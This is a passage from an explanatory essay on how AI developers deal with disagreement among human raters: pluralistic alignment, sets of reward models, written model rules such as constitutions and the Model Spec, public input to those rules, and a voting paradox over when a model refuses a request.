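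Some model behaviour affects people outside the conversation. Gârbacea would let users choose tone, length, format and technical level, but keep factual accuracy and protection against harm the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between and require safeguards. Many difficult cases are in this middle category or on its edge. A user asking how to discipline a pet might prefer a list of physical methods, but the pet has an interest too, so someone other than the user has to decide where personal preference ends.

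### Several views in one answer

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a model personalised to predict what one user wants may not be able to represent the disagreements in a population. They distinguish three goals: covering the range of views people hold, following a stated perspective faithfully, and giving answers in the proportions found in a population.

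A model can match a population's overall answers and still misrepresent the groups within it. Suppose two equally large groups choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts 20% and 80%. Its overall answer, 50%, matches the population, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. A model can also respond to a label such as "conservative" with a stereotype, as the simulated voters in Chile suggest.

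Covering several views suits public questions, where a user may want to know what others think before forming an opinion. It also doesn't require the model to guess who is asking. However, such answers tend to be longer, and length is the most common cause of diverging preferences in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The developer also has to decide which views to include. Of the 38 combinations of goal and reference group that Wu and Bodhwani identified in earlier work, only four concerned coverage of views, while 16 concerned following a perspective and 18 concerned matching proportions.

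A developer can train several reward models that together reproduce people's choices. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits such a set without first sorting annotators into groups. In the example with answers of three lengths, two reward models reproduce all three pairwise shares exactly, which no single reward model can do. One has a weight of 55% and ranks the long answer first. The other has a weight of 45% and ranks the medium answer first and the long one last. The developer can then show an answer from each, let the user choose between them, look for a consensus statement, or pick one at random.

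### Deciding by written rule

Some disagreements call for a decision that applies to everyone, and developers increasingly write these decisions down. Anthropic has trained models with a constitution, a list of principles that an AI model uses to judge responses, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. A written rule can protect a minority that would be outvoted in every comparison of two responses. Critics can also read the rule and dispute it, whereas a reward model's trade-offs are hard to find.

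OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), limiting harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI sets firm limits, and within them the model should serve what people value, usually by following their instructions. The revision also drops much of the earlier guidance on style. This broadly fits Gârbacea's proposal to leave taste to the user and set limits centrally. But OpenAI also wants models to use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, so people can still disagree about what a value such as care requires in a particular case.

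Halpern and colleagues make the more basic objection that a constitution is itself the product of combining people's preferences about principles, and that somebody has to use discretion when the principles conflict. Writing a rule therefore moves the disagreement to the drafting stage. Developers have responded by consulting the public. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec and changed parts of the document. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used public input to write principles for a language model.

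Public input makes the drafting more open, but voting on principles has problems of its own. Suppose that a rule tells the model to refuse if a request is dangerous and the user has no good reason for it. Three equally large groups consider one request:

| Group | Is it dangerous? | Does the user lack a good reason? | Should the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
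| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In a hypothetical case, everyone accepts and consistently applies the rule that a model should refuse a request if it is dangerous and the user lacks a good reason, and should otherwise comply. Two-thirds think the request is dangerous, and two-thirds think the user lacks a good reason, so a model that follows the majority on each condition will refuse. Yet two-thirds think it should comply. The model's response therefore depends on whether the drafters have the public vote on each condition or on the final decision.

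Written rules are still useful despite this objection. Drafters can discuss a conflict openly, explain their decision and revise it, which is better than letting the outcome depend on how many labels were collected under each instruction. Gârbacea compares this to legal systems, which make binding rules for people who disagree about values. But making a rule public does not make it neutral, and a survey of 1,000 people will include few members of most small minorities.

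### Matching the answer to the disagreement

None of these methods suits every case, and a developer could use several in the same model.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Suitable response by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Some annotators miss a factual error | Correct the labels, since there is no difference in preference to preserve |
| Taste | 356 words or 53 | Let the user choose, or learn from their choices |
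| Unclear request | "Pretend to be a PostgreSQL server" | Have the model ask or cover both readings |
| Public questions | How to reduce income inequality | Present several views, or use proportional shares if each answer must give only one |
| Possible harm to others | Physical discipline of a pet | Set a written rule and explain it |
| High stakes for a few | Information about the Pell Grant | Identify the group and measure how much it stands to gain |

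Nash learning is most useful when everyone has to share one policy, majorities conflict, and the developer has only anonymous comparisons. Soft labels and distributional reward models help earlier, by showing where people may be divided. A wide spread can come from a dispute over values, two readings of the prompt, or careless annotators, so a developer who uses it to find contested prompts still has to read them, and ideally ask the annotators, before choosing what to do.
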